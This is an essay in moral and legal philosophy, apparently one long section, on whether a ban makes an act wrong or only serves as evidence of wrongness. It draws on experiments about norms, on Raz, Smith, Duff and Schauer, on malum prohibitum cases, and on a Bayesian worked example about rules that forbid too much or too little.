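*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) measured people's own opinions separately from their beliefs about what others think. Before the United States Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people, described in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read an article saying the Court was likely to rule in favour, and others read a different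 version. The first group became more supportive of same-sex marriage and also thought that other people were more supportive.

The actual ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the decision. After it, respondents saw Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes hadn't changed. The researchers found the same pattern in a separate dataset. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the pattern appeared among both liberals and conservatives.

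This result is hard to explain if the general form of the definition thesis is true. If someone had called same-sex marriage wrong and meant only that the law forbade it, they should have dropped that opinion on the day of the ruling. Instead, opponents mostly seem to have concluded that they were now in a smaller minority. Their reaction makes sense if they took the ruling as information about the country's views and went on judging the marriages for themselves.

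Other researchers have found that legal change does affect attitudes, though not always in the direction of the law. The psychologist Eric Hehman and colleagues studied anti-gay bias across the United States and found that it fell more sharply in states that passed their own legislation, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that hadn't legalized same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court did, bias had been falling, but the national ruling was associated with an increase, according to Inverse. A national average could hide these opposite changes. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, found a backlash even in Israel, where the American court has no authority. When a law makes people angrier about what it allows, it affects their opinions without defining their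 moral words.

It is hard to tell whether a law changed people's moral views or followed them. American cities began requiring people to pick up after their dogs, and many owners now think they ought to. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, point out that the ordinances may have produced this view or resulted from it. They suggest checking whether a law also changes views about conduct it doesn't cover. For example, American law bans some insider trading but doesn't ban trading by someone who happens to overhear a secret. If the ban also made people disapprove of the eavesdropper, it would have changed their moral views.

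This gives a good way to tell whether a ban persuades people that something is wrong or defines what "wrong" means. If "wrong" meant "illegal", a ban on some insider trading would make people disapprove of exactly the trades it covers. If their disapproval spreads to legal trades, they have taken the ban as a reason to think badly of insider trading in general. So even a law that strongly affects people's morals could be evidence against the definition thesis.

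### "Cruel, but I'm not criticising him"

The experiments on rules mostly use thin terms such as "wrong" and "OK". The local form concerns thicker words such as "murder", for which the evidence is less direct. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter studied whether someone can use a thick word and then take back the condemnation, for example by calling Tom's behaviour rude and then adding that this isn't meant as a criticism of him.

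Willemsen and Reuter borrowed the test from linguistics. If a host says "There is the door", a guest may take this as a request to leave. But the host can add "I don't mean that you should go" without contradicting himself, so the request isn't part of the sentence's meaning. Someone who says that Tom is a bachelor and then denies that he is unmarried does contradict himself. Willemsen and Reuter asked people how contradictory various sentences sounded, to see whether thick words are more like the host's remark or the word "bachelor".

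Willemsen explains in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy* that taking back the evaluation in a negative thick word sounded more contradictory than taking back a hint like the one about the door, but less contradictory than denying something the sentence strictly entails. People found it easier to take back praise than criticism. "What she did was honest, but I'm not saying anything good about her" sounds less odd than "What she did was cruel, but I'm not saying anything bad about her." Willemsen and Reuter ran three follow-up studies in *Separability and the Effect of Valence* and concluded that the best explanation is a difference in the social norms for using positive and negative words. Perhaps people hold speakers to their criticism more firmly than to their praise.

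"It was murder, and quite right too" sounds odd, but that doesn't prove that "murder" means wrongful killing. Bianca Cepollaro, who commented on Willemsen's article, warned that the results don't refute either side. Philosophers who think the evaluation is part of the meaning can say that listeners charitably interpret a strange sentence non-literally. Their opponents can say that people hear the word and the criticism together so often that separating them feels wrong.

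Another experiment is more relevant to the dispute about murder. Willemsen and Judith Martens asked people to imagine a woman who calls something Jim did cruel, but adds that she doesn't mean he ought to have acted differently. People rated how contradictory such statements were, and the ratings were below the midpoint of the scale for every thick word tested. If "murder" works like "cruel", Anscombe was right that people can understand the claim that a murder was justified, even if hardly anybody wants to make it.

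None of these experiments tests whether the *law* supplies a word's descriptive part. Researchers could test this by asking people how contradictory it sounds to say "It was murder, but I'm not saying it broke any law", and then asking about the same sentence with "smuggling" in place of "murder". If the argument about constitutive rules is right, the smuggling sentence should sound much more contradictory.

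Large collections of text could also help, and Willemsen, Reuter and Lucien Baumgartner have been developing ways to study thick words in them. Researchers could compare how judges use "cruel" in court opinions with how people use it in ordinary writing. If judges were more likely to use the word without condemning anybody, it might have a separate legal sense. But judges also tend to write with restraint, so researchers would need to check whether judges use all critical words less harshly.

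People's moral views may also influence what they count as law. The legal philosopher Brian Flanagan and the psychologist Ivar Hannikainen asked people about grossly immoral statutes and found that they tended not to regard them as law in the full sense, even if a legislature had enacted them. This view is closer to natural law theory than most positivists would have expected. It also makes law a poor tool for defining moral words, since some people would have to decide whether a ban was evil before they could say whether it was fully law.

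### What people mean and what is wrong

Usage is the main evidence for what a word means, but a list of the acts that people call wrong isn't enough. Suppose someone condemns every illegal act and no legal ones. She may mean "illegal" by "wrong", or she may believe that everyone has a duty to obey the law and that nothing else matters morally. Her verdicts would be the same either way. To find out what she means, we would have to ask her about a change in the law, or about an unjust law, and see whether the question confuses her. Asking children about a school with no rule against hitting is very useful for the same reason.

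The answers still can't show whether hitting is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between asking whether a judgement is moral, rather than legal or religious, and asking whether it is correct. It criticizes psychologists for sometimes writing as if evidence about the first question answered the second. The 11% of people who accepted ancient slavery were presumably making a moral judgement, but that is no reason to think they were right, and being in the majority didn't make the other 89% right.

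Even if a survey found that everyone used "wrong" to mean "forbidden", the moral question would remain open. The survey would show that English had lost a word for criticising laws. A sailor who thought his officers should not have whipped him could still object that it hurt, that he had done little to deserve it, and that a fine would have worked as well, but he would need a word other than "wrong" to describe what they had done.

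## Can a ban make a harmless act wrong?

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Someone who drove to work on the left the Friday before did nothing wrong, but doing the same on Monday was wrong because it could have killed someone. The word "wrong" meant the same on both days, so a ban can change whether an act is wrong without changing what any word means. Opponents of the definition thesis can accept this.

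The change in the law made driving on the left dangerous by changing what drivers expected. The government publicized the new rule, and drivers came to expect everyone else to be on the right and relied on this on blind bends. Anyone who stayed on the left would meet them head-on. If the publicity had failed and most Swedes had stayed on the left, a careful driver would have stayed there too, despite the law.

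By the Monday, however, driving on the left was no longer harmless. It is harder to explain how a ban could make an act wrong if the act stays harmless. Suppose a driver in the Arizona desert comes to a red light at three in the morning. She can see for miles in every direction, and nobody else is around. She slows down, looks both ways and drives through. She put nobody in danger, so if she did wrong, it was for some other reason.

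### Reasons waiting for a trigger

In Enoch's terms, the Swedish law triggered a reason drivers already had, the reason not to endanger people. Requests seem to work differently. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch imagines asking a colleague to read a mediocre draft on a subject that doesn't interest them. The colleague had no reason to read it before the request and now has one, apparently just because Enoch asked. He calls this "robust" reason-giving. The person asking wants the request itself to count, and would be disappointed if the colleague read the draft only to please the head of department.

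Enoch concludes that even a request triggers a reason that was already there, roughly a reason to do what colleagues ask, within limits. Without such a reason, wanting to be obeyed doesn't give anyone a reason to obey. For example, a brutal dictator's young son may order people about and fully intend them to obey, but they have a reason to do so only because his father might hurt somebody if they don't.

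On this view, a law can give people reasons in the same unmysterious way as a rise in the price of milk, but it doesn't always do so. Enoch says someone can have a merely legal reason without having a real reason, just as someone can have an imaginary friend without having a friend. He thinks laws in a decent system often trigger real reasons, but he expects these to vary from law to law, and some stupid or corrupt laws trigger none. So anyone who thinks the desert driver did wrong has to name a reason the driver already had that the red light triggered. Fear of a fine would be a reason to stop, but it wouldn't make it immoral to drive on.

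### Five candidates

Coordination also explains why some laws outside traffic create obligations. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, describes a stretch of countryside spoiled by so many barbecues that one more or one fewer makes no difference. Then the government bans barbecues except at a few sites. If enough people are likely to comply, the place may recover, and each visitor's restraint now does a little good. Raz thinks visitors have an obligation to obey this law, although they had no reason to hold back before it.

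Aquinas gives a different account in his *Summa Theologiae*, where he holds that human laws derive from natural law in two ways. Sometimes lawmakers draw a conclusion from it, as when they infer from "do no harm" that people must not kill. At other times they settle a detail that natural law leaves open. Natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished but doesn't fix the sentence, just as the general idea of a house doesn't fix its shape. Aquinas called this settling of details *determinatio*. The contemporary natural lawyer Finnis describes it as a free choice that is guided by reason but can't be deduced.

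Farmers along a river ought not to ruin the water for people downstream, but until somebody sets a limit, it may be unclear how much waste each farm can discharge. Once there is a limit, a farmer who exceeds it fails in a duty he already had. Finnis's *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory* (1984) also uses river pollution as its main example, and describes the law as a seamless web, meaning that people may not choose which parts to follow. Raz agreed that lawyers and officials present the law this way, but denied that this gives anyone a reason to treat it that way. He also argued that ten years later, a farmer who keeps to the limits achieves nothing if everyone else has forgotten them, and that if everyone keeps to them, his reason for joining in is that the other farmers do so.

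Fair play could make breaking a ban wrong even when it harms no one. Suppose a gardener hoses her roses after dark during a drought, despite a hosepipe ban. The reservoir doesn't noticeably drop, and nobody copies her because nobody knows. But her neighbours have let their roses die, and they would resent what she did. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which citizens owe to each other, not to the government.

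Consent is the simplest way to acquire a new duty. Taxi drivers, anglers and doctors who run drug trials often have to promise in writing to follow certain conditions before they get permission. If they break a condition, they break their word, even if the condition is pointless. Locke extended this idea to whole legal systems. He thought that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by living in its territory, or even by travelling freely on the highway.

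Respect for democracy is the last reason a ban might make a harmless act wrong. When citizens disagree about what the law should be, they can vote, and someone who ignores the result seems to treat her own opinion as worth more than everyone else's. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, argues in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism* that citizens may have a civic duty to obey even a "dumb" regulation out of respect for the process that produced it, as long as the regulation isn't illiberal. They would have to judge for themselves whether it is illiberal, so even here the ban alone doesn't determine whether disobeying is wrong.

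### Doubts about a duty to obey

In 1973 the American philosopher M. B. E. Smith argued that people have no obligation to do something merely because the law requires it, not even one that other reasons could outweigh. He held that this was true even under a just government. He accepted that people sometimes ought to obey a particular law on a particular occasion. His arguments appear in *Smith, “Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?”*, MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on his article.

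Smith's objection to fair play is that people have no right to insist on someone's obedience when it doesn't affect their interests. If the gardener's watering costs her neighbours nothing, their own sacrifice doesn't entitle them to demand one from her. Raz similarly thought that an act can't be unfair if it harms nobody and doesn't interfere with any public good. Both assume that treating people unfairly always does some harm, which is doubtful. A student who cheats in an exam with a fixed pass mark takes nothing from the other candidates, but they would still call it unfair. On the other hand, letting her roses die too would have left the gardener worse off and nobody better off.

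A. John Simmons, another American sceptic, argued that people owe a fair share only for benefits they have accepted. In one of his examples, a man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well and then creeps out at night to draw water from it. He is clearly a free rider. But most people don't accept national defence or public order that way, because they would get these benefits whatever they did. Rawls later suggested that ordinary citizens have a natural duty to support just institutions instead. Simmons replied that this doesn't explain why people should have a special duty to their own country, since Norway's institutions may be as just as New Zealand's.

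A duty to obey the law is hard to base on consent, because hardly anyone has consented. Raz recalled taking an oath to obey only once, during his national service, when he would have faced a court martial for refusing. He didn't think the oath bound him. Some philosophers have treated voting as consent, but if not voting also counts as consent, there is no way to refuse. Smith also doubted that voters give authority to the winners, especially if they voted for somebody else.

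People often defend a duty to obey the law by asking what would happen if everyone broke it. Smith replied that many innocent things would be disastrous if everyone did them. Nobody could leave a lift, for example, if everybody always let someone else out first. To make the question fair, we would have to ask what would happen if everyone broke the law only when doing so had the best results. Smith thought the results would be fine. Some of his critics think people are too bad at judging when breaking the law would be best, but he answered that this shows, at most, that people should behave as if they had a duty to obey.

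Smith also tried to measure how strong a general duty to obey the law would be. He considered an act that was illegal but had nothing else wrong with it, such as driving past a stop sign on an empty road, and judged it a trivial wrong at most. He also judged that breaking the law makes a murder hardly any worse, and concluded that moral philosophers could ignore such a weak duty. The stop sign example won't persuade anyone who already thinks that drivers should always stop. Murder may be a misleading case because it is already so bad, whereas tax evasion does seem worse for being illegal.

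Raz thought that obeying the law would often be the wrong motive. He said he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrained from murder out of respect for the law. He argued that the better a law is, the more reason people have to do what it requires, and the less that reason depends on the law. He admitted this was overstated, because laws like the barbecue ban do make a moral difference. That difference varies from person to person. A worker whose tools could injure passers-by should follow the official safety rules if the experts who wrote them know more than he does. The greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals has no such reason to defer to the rules on drug safety.

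Raz allowed for one kind of duty that could cover harmless acts. Some people identify with their country much as they do with a friend, and would feel they were betraying it by breaking its laws for convenience, even if nobody suffered. He thought this attitude was valuable if the country deserved it, and that it gave those who had it a real obligation. But nobody has to feel this way about a country, so running the same red light could be wrong for one driver and not for another.

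The sceptics seem right that no single reason to obey covers every law and every citizen. This weakens the case for any particular ban less than it seems to, since someone defending a hosepipe ban needs only a reason that applies to hosepipes. It is a bigger problem for legislators who want to punish harmless breaches of the law.

### Five years for a missing permit

*The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law* (Lee and Sarch, 2023) describes an imaginary chemist, Rhea, who has spent decades disposing of hazardous waste. Her company starts to produce a new kind of waste, "stinkum", which burns skin and causes cancer unless it is treated with the right chemicals. Rhea treats it more carefully than the industry's standards require, but she doesn't get the required permit because she hates paperwork. Under American federal law, she could face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000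 for each day of the offence.

Disposing of waste safely but without a permit looks like a *malum prohibitum*, an act that is not wrong apart from the law against it. According to Lee and Sarch, the term originally marked offences from which the king could grant exemptions, because in theory he had created them. Modern legislatures have created many more. It is a federal crime, for example, for an American trader not to report a cash payment of over $10,000 to the tax authorities. But a conviction condemns the offender as well as penalizing her, so on a traditional view legislators may criminalize only what is morally wrong. People who hold this view must abandon it, give up such offences, or explain why committing them is wrong.

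The American philosopher Douglas Husak doubts that any account of how a ban makes a harmless act wrong can justify punishment. He raised the problem in 2005 for retributivists, who think that the state may punish people only if they deserve it. It is easy to explain why a murderer deserves punishment, because murder is wrong with or without a statute. But if Smith and Raz are right about the duty to obey, breaking the law isn't enough to make Rhea deserve prison, and it is hard to find another reason why she would.

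Duff answers that an act can be wrong before it becomes a crime, even if it wouldn't be wrong without any law at all. Once a legislature has set up a reasonable tax system, for example, citizens have a civic duty to pay, even before any criminal statute covers non-payment. If legislators later make non-payment a crime, they are punishing something that was already wrong. Similarly, Duff could say that Rhea had a duty to get a permit because the permit rule serves the common good and isn't too burdensome.

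The legal philosopher Victor Tadros offered a counterexample. Suppose so many people carry knives in public that others do nothing wrong by carrying them for protection. Ordinary regulations don't persuade enough people to stop, but a criminal ban does. The streets become safer, and nobody needs a knife for protection any more. Carrying one is now wrong, seemingly *because* legislators made it a crime. Duff replied that the legislators had criminalized carrying a knife without a good defensive reason, which was already wrong under the earlier regulation. He argued that the ban only left fewer people with a good reason.

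Duff's reply saves his principle, but Tadros is still right that the ban changed what someone walking home at night may carry. It did so in the same way as Sweden's traffic law, by changing what other people do. Nothing like that happens in Rhea's case. Her waste is equally safe with or without the permit, so Duff has to rely on her civic duty to follow a useful rule even when following it does no good. Officials need some way to tell competent chemists from overconfident ones, and they can't do it if every chemist who feels competent ignores them. That is a good argument for having the rule, but Smith would still ask why Rhea in particular had to obey it.

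Stuart Green, another theorist of criminal law, looks for familiar wrongs in regulatory offences. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book on white-collar crime, *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing*, explains wrongfulness as violating everyday norms, such as those against cheating, deception and breaking promises. If Rhea's competitors spent months getting permits, she may have cheated them. If she promised a client to follow the permit rules, she broke that promise. If she did neither, Green may have no grounds for calling her act wrong.

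Green (2015) argued in *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum* that every real offence is partly *malum in se* and partly *malum prohibitum*. An offence might be 80 per cent the first and 20 per cent the second. Fishing without a licence breaks an administrative rule, but it may also take fish from a stock that other people have paid to maintain. Nobody could calculate the percentages, but Green's approach at least draws attention to what a particular offender did. It doesn't justify every conviction, because an offence that usually involves cheating may involve none in a case like Rhea's.

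Legislators might seem able to settle whether Rhea's conduct is wrong by declaring it wrong. *What We Say When We Criminalise*, Fassnidge's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, treats criminalization as a speech act, which is something people do by saying something. When legislators create an offence, they declare that people have an obligation not to commit it, and that offenders are liable to punishment and must answer for what they did. In law, these declarations become true by being made, much as a registrar marries two people by pronouncing them married.

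Fassnidge argues that if moral wrongness plays any part in creating an offence, it does so through an implicit assertion that the conduct is morally wrong. The public has to infer this assertion from the context, for instance from the fact that obligation, punishment and having to answer for oneself are together a fitting response to moral wrongdoing. But asserting something doesn't make it true, so legislators who assert that chemists like Rhea act wrongly may be mistaken. The general form of the definition thesis implies that they couldn't be, because the conduct would be "wrong" as soon as the ban came into force.

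### The red light in the desert

The driver in Arizona broke the law, put nobody at risk and saved herself about a minute. The table shows what each account implies about her.

| Account | Did she do wrong? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Nobody was there to rely on her stopping |
| Determination | Probably | The light settles what careful driving requires at that junction |
| Fair play | Disputed | Other drivers wait at red lights, but her waiting wouldn't have helped them |
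| Consent | Only if she promised to obey | Few people promise to obey every signal |
| Respect for democracy | Yes, slightly | She put her own judgement above a rule made on everyone's behalf |
| Smith | Trivially, if at all | Her act was illegal but had nothing else wrong with it |
| Raz | Only if she identifies with her country and its law | She would then be disloyal, even though she harmed nobody |
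| Duff | Yes, unless she had a justification | She broke a legitimate regulation |

Natural lawyers have the strongest case against her. McCall (2016), in *Why Is It Good to Stop at a Red Light*, defends their view that human laws can bind people in conscience. Aquinas allowed exceptions when obeying a law to the letter would do serious harm and there was no time to consult anyone. His example was a besieged city whose law keeps the gates shut while some of its defenders are outside, fleeing the enemy. Waiting a minute in the desert does no such harm, so he would presumably have told the driver to wait. She could reply that the vague duty was to drive carefully, and that she fulfilled it by slowing down and looking both ways.

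The fair play account makes a weaker case against the driver than against the gardener. The gardener used scarce water that her neighbours had agreed to save, while the driver saved a minute that nobody else could have used. *Theory of Compliance*, a set of University of Hong Kong course notes, takes a similar view of jaywalking in the middle of the night. On that view, fairness counts against people like the businessman who insists on strict legality to protect his own interests but supports arbitrary government action against unpopular religions.

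She also doesn't seem to have disrespected anyone. Her fellow citizens wanted a rule that would keep junctions safe, and many would probably have made an exception for her if they had thought of it. Several American states let motorcyclists ride through a red light that has failed to detect them. She could show respect for the legislature by paying her fine without complaint. Someone who takes democracy more seriously could answer that legislators have already considered exceptions and didn't include hers.

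Suppose a police officer saw the driver run the red light. In Arizona this is normally a civil violation, while in England it is a criminal offence. If legislators implicitly assert that an act is morally wrong when they make it a crime, then England's have condemned drivers like her and Arizona's have not. That difference can't determine whether she did wrong, because running the light on an equally empty road in England would have been the same act. It does affect what the state has to justify, and Husak's doubts about desert apply more directly to an English conviction than to an Arizona ticket.

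She also has to be right about the road. At three in the morning she may be more tired than she realizes, and an unlit cyclist is hard to see. Raz's point about safety rules would then apply to her, because traffic lights are usually installed for a reason, and the engineers who designed the junction may know something about it that she doesn't.

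## How strong a sign of wrongness is a ban?

A ban is evidence that an act is wrong, but legislators and regulators forbid some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. The more often they do either, the weaker that evidence is. Similarly, a red light gives a driver who doesn't know the road some reason to think a junction is dangerous, but that reason is weaker if many safe junctions have lights or many dangerous ones don't.

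### Guide dogs and bears

A restaurant owner who wants her customers to eat in peace puts up a sign that reads "No dogs allowed". The sign forbids a well-behaved guide dog but allows a bear. The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used this example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), which summarizes the theory in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Like most rules, the sign is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It is over-inclusive because it forbids some acts that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, like bringing in the guide dog, and under-inclusive because it allows some acts that its purpose does give reason to forbid, like bringing in the bear.

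If the owner had written her purpose into the rule, as "No annoying animals", the waiters would be left arguing with customers about what is annoying, while anyone can recognize a dog. So she chose a feature that is easy to check and goes with the trouble often enough. DeCew's (1994) review, *Playing By the Rules*, quotes Schauer's description of rules as "crude probabilistic generalizations". A minimum drinking age of 21, for example, lets some people drink who can't do it responsibly.

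If a restaurant's waiters let in every quiet dog, its "no dogs" sign is only a rule of thumb. Schauer thought a real rule gives people a reason to follow it even when following it doesn't serve its purpose. He discussed a park that bans vehicles, where someone wants to put up a war memorial that includes a vehicle. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought the purpose of the ban, such as peace and quiet, should decide whether to allow the memorial. Schauer thought the ban still counted against it. If officials follow Schauer, they will forbid more harmless things, so their bans will be weaker evidence of harm. If they follow Fuller and make exceptions freely, a ban they still apply after looking at the case is stronger evidence.

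### Other reasons why bans and wrongs come apart

Many rules need a cut-off. Where people may drive at sixteen, a careful girl one day short of sixteen can't drive, but her reckless older brother can. Officials can also move a cut-off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, usually required at least two good late-stage trials of a drug. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would normally be enough (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). This made a drug with one good trial easier to approve, although nobody had learned anything new about the drug.

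Some bans deliberately cover acts that hardly anyone objects to. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) discusses offences that legislators create because the wrong they care about is hard to prove or deter. Burglary is hard to prove, so many legislatures have made it a crime to possess burglar's tools, sometimes without requiring proof that the owner planned a burglary. In New York, this made it possible to convict people for having a screwdriver. Bentham called such crimes "presumed offences". In his day it was a felony for a mother to conceal the birth of an illegitimate child, because concealment suggested that she had killed the baby or meant to. A ban like this may be good evidence that people who break it have done something else wrong, but it is very little evidence that the banned act, such as owning a screwdriver, is itself wrong.

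Other bans make supervision easier. Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, gives the example of paid investment advisers, who must register before they advise anyone. An unregistered adviser commits an offence even if all her clients get good advice.

Political compromise affects what a law covers. For example, the Soviet Union and other states kept political groups out of the Genocide Convention. Laws also become outdated. The United States Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases worth more than twenty dollars, which was a lot of money in 1791. Schauer pointed out that this threshold still applies, though inflation has made it absurdly low.

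Regulators may also forbid too much because they fear blame. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives too much weight to the harm done by drugs it approves and too little to the harm done by keeping useful drugs off the market. If an approved drug kills someone, the family knows whom to blame, but if an unapproved drug would have saved someone, usually nobody finds out.

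In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's simple model, a drug's benefits raise a patient's chance of survival by *i*, and its side effects lower it by *r*. A patient who only wants to stay alive should take the drug if *i* is greater than *r*. Someone who gives deaths caused by the drug a weight of *w* will accept it only if *i* is at least *w* × *r*. If *w* is 1.5, a drug that saves fifteen patients in a hundred and kills ten is only just acceptable, even though five more patients survive with it than without it.

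Zeckhauser's wife faced a similar choice when she had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors disliked offering a bone marrow transplant because the procedure killed 4 per cent of patients. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that the transplant would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had it and recovered. Her recovery doesn't show that the guess was right, but if it was, refusing would have been a mistake.

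Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that their picture of the FDA is simplified and that the agency's bias towards caution is not well documented. Blame can also push regulators to approve drugs faster. Two weeks after AIDS activists protested at the FDA in October 1988, the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs, and its typical review times fell by about half between 1993 and 2003. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026) reports concern that many drugs now reach the market based on insufficient studies. So we can't assume without evidence that a regulator is too cautious.

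Plenty of wrongs are legal, too. Some are too private for the law, like betraying a friend's secret. Some are so new that no specific law covers them yet. England had no specific offence of photographing up a stranger's skirt until 2019, years after phones acquired cameras. Others would cost too much to police. A law against malicious gossip would require courts to establish what thousands of people said in private. And sometimes the people who profit from a wrong help decide whether to ban it. When Parliament debated the slave trade, some of its members had money in Caribbean plantations.

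### A hundred proposed tests

In this invented example, researchers propose 100 tests of treatments on people, 20 of which would be wrong even if no law forbade them. A law forbids 19 of those 20, but also 32 of the 80 acceptable tests. So 19 of the 51 tests it forbids are wrong on their merits.

Someone who knows nothing else about a test should put the chance that it is wrong at 20 per cent before checking the rule. If the rule forbids the test, the chance rises to 19/51, or about 37 per cent. If the rule permits it, the chance falls to 1/49, or about 2 per cent. This ban is evidence of wrongness, but a forbidden test is still more likely to be acceptable than wrong.

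The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the proportion of tests that are wrong, *h* the proportion of wrong tests that the rule forbids, and *f* the proportion of acceptable tests that it forbids. Then:

chance that a forbidden test is wrong = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the example, *p* is 0.2, *h* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.4, which gives 0.19/0.51. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*. Here the rule is about 2.4 times as likely to forbid a wrong test as an acceptable one.

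The table shows what happens if the rule is more or less accurate.

| Rule | Wrong tests forbidden (of 20) | Acceptable tests forbidden (of 80) | Chance a forbidden test is wrong | Chance a permitted test is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 32 | 37% | 2% |
| Catches every wrong test | 20 | 32 | 38% | 0% |
| Half as many needless bans | 19 | 16 | 54% | 2% |
| Hardly any needless bans | 19 | 1 | 95% | 1% |
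| Forbids very little | 5 | 1 | 83% | 16% |
| Forbids nearly everything | 20 | 76 | 21% | 0% |
| Forbids half of each at random | 10 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

Banning the last wrong test that a rule had missed hardly changes how strongly a ban indicates wrongness, but halving the number of needless bans changes it a lot. A ban under a very strict rule is therefore weak evidence that an act is wrong, though permission under that rule is useful evidence that an act is acceptable. A rule that forbids very little resembles the oldest parts of criminal law, which cover a few terrible acts and ignore most of the ways people mistreat each other. If all we know about an act is that it is a serious crime of this kind, it is probably wrong. But the fact that someone treated a friend legally is only weak evidence that they treated the friend well.

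The result also depends on how common wrong tests are. If the original rule had the same error rates but only 5 per cent of proposed tests were wrong, a forbidden test would be wrong about 11 per cent of the time. If half were wrong, the figure would be about 70 per cent. The rates also have to come from the right group of tests, because researchers who know the rule will seldom propose a test that breaks it, and those who do may be unusually reckless or have unusually good reasons.

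A rule can be worth having even if most of what it forbids is harmless. If the 19 wrong tests would have killed people and the other 32 would only have saved some time, regulators who can't tell them apart should forbid all 51. Supporters of the rule can admit that most of the forbidden tests are harmless without weakening their case. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about opponents of bans in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007). The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops that could sell banned products, and Yudkowsky replied that a poor mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. He was surprised that people took this as an argument for regulation, because he meant it only as a prediction that supporters of the shops should accept too.

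### What the rule stands in for

Suppose the rule forbids testing any drug that hasn't been through a long animal study. Its purpose is to protect volunteers from drugs whose effects nobody understands. But 60 of the 100 tests use familiar drugs, which doctors have prescribed for years for some other illness. The same invented tests might then divide like this:

| | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
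| Familiar drugs | 1 wrong out of 30 | 1 wrong out of 30 |
| New drugs | 18 wrong out of 21 | 0 wrong out of 19 |
| All tests | 19 wrong out of 51 | 1 wrong out of 49 |

Someone who learns that a forbidden test uses a familiar drug should lower their estimate of the chance that it is wrong from 37 per cent to about 3 per cent. The chance is the same for a permitted test of a familiar drug, so the ban is no longer evidence of wrongness. The missing animal study mattered as a sign that nobody knew what the drug did to people, but doctors already know what a familiar drug does. For new drugs, 86 per cent of forbidden tests are wrong, so the ban is much stronger evidence than it first seemed.

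A critic who says "It's dangerous, and besides, the regulations forbid it" may be counting one reason twice. If regulators forbade the test only because tests like it are often dangerous, the ban adds nothing for someone who has already measured the danger. It still adds something if the regulators know more, as they may have seen confidential reports of a similar drug damaging people's livers, for instance. The greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, in Raz's example, could ignore the ban as evidence, but most people who think they can do so lack that expertise.

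### Judging one's own case

The obvious reply is that people who want to break a rule are bad judges of whether they know enough to do so. A company with money in a drug will easily believe that the drug is well understood. Suppose that the researchers behind all 30 forbidden tests of familiar drugs say they know their drug is safe, and so do those behind 15 of the 21 forbidden tests of new drugs, including 13 of the wrong ones. An outsider then hears this assurance about 45 tests, of which 14, or 31 per cent, are wrong. That is barely lower than the 37 per cent for all forbidden tests. So although most of these researchers are right, their confidence is almost worthless as evidence.

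Schauer gave a similar argument for strict rules. He imagined a police officer who wants to bug a suspect without a court order and is convinced that this will stop dangerous crimes and do no harm. The officer may be right, but if officers can break the rule whenever they feel this sure, some will be wrong. Schauer asked whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. He added that a sensible person might bind herself to a rule in advance, because she is likely to underestimate her own errors.

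This is a good argument for having rules, but it doesn't make every forbidden act wrong. Schauer said the comparison wouldn't always favour the rule, and he offered no measurements of how much people overrate their own judgement. He also described what he called the "asymmetry of authority". Even if an officer ought to do whatever is best all things considered, the people who write the rules may be right to stop her, because they expect officers in her position to misjudge what is best too often. They may even be justified in penalizing her when she judged correctly. American courts, for example, exclude illegally obtained evidence even if seizing it was for the best. So a justified penalty doesn't prove that the person penalized did wrong.

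A person who thinks she is an exception can check by asking somebody who has nothing to gain, writing down beforehand what would change her mind, or asking the regulators what they were worried about. In *Law's Halo* (1986), the legal philosopher Donald Regan denies that there is a general obligation to obey the law, but he still considers what a citizen must do before she disobeys. Someone who breaks a safety rule without making such checks may be acting wrongly even if nobody gets hurt, because she had no good reason to think the risk to others was small.

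### Arguments that lean on the word

An appeal to the law is an argument that an act is wrong because it is illegal, or acceptable because it is legal. Logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy. It is invalid as a proof, since 32 of the 51 forbidden tests were acceptable. But someone who says "It's banned, so there's probably something wrong with it" may be reasoning well, depending on the ban. It is a mistake to treat moderate evidence as conclusive, or to keep relying on it after learning the facts behind the rule.

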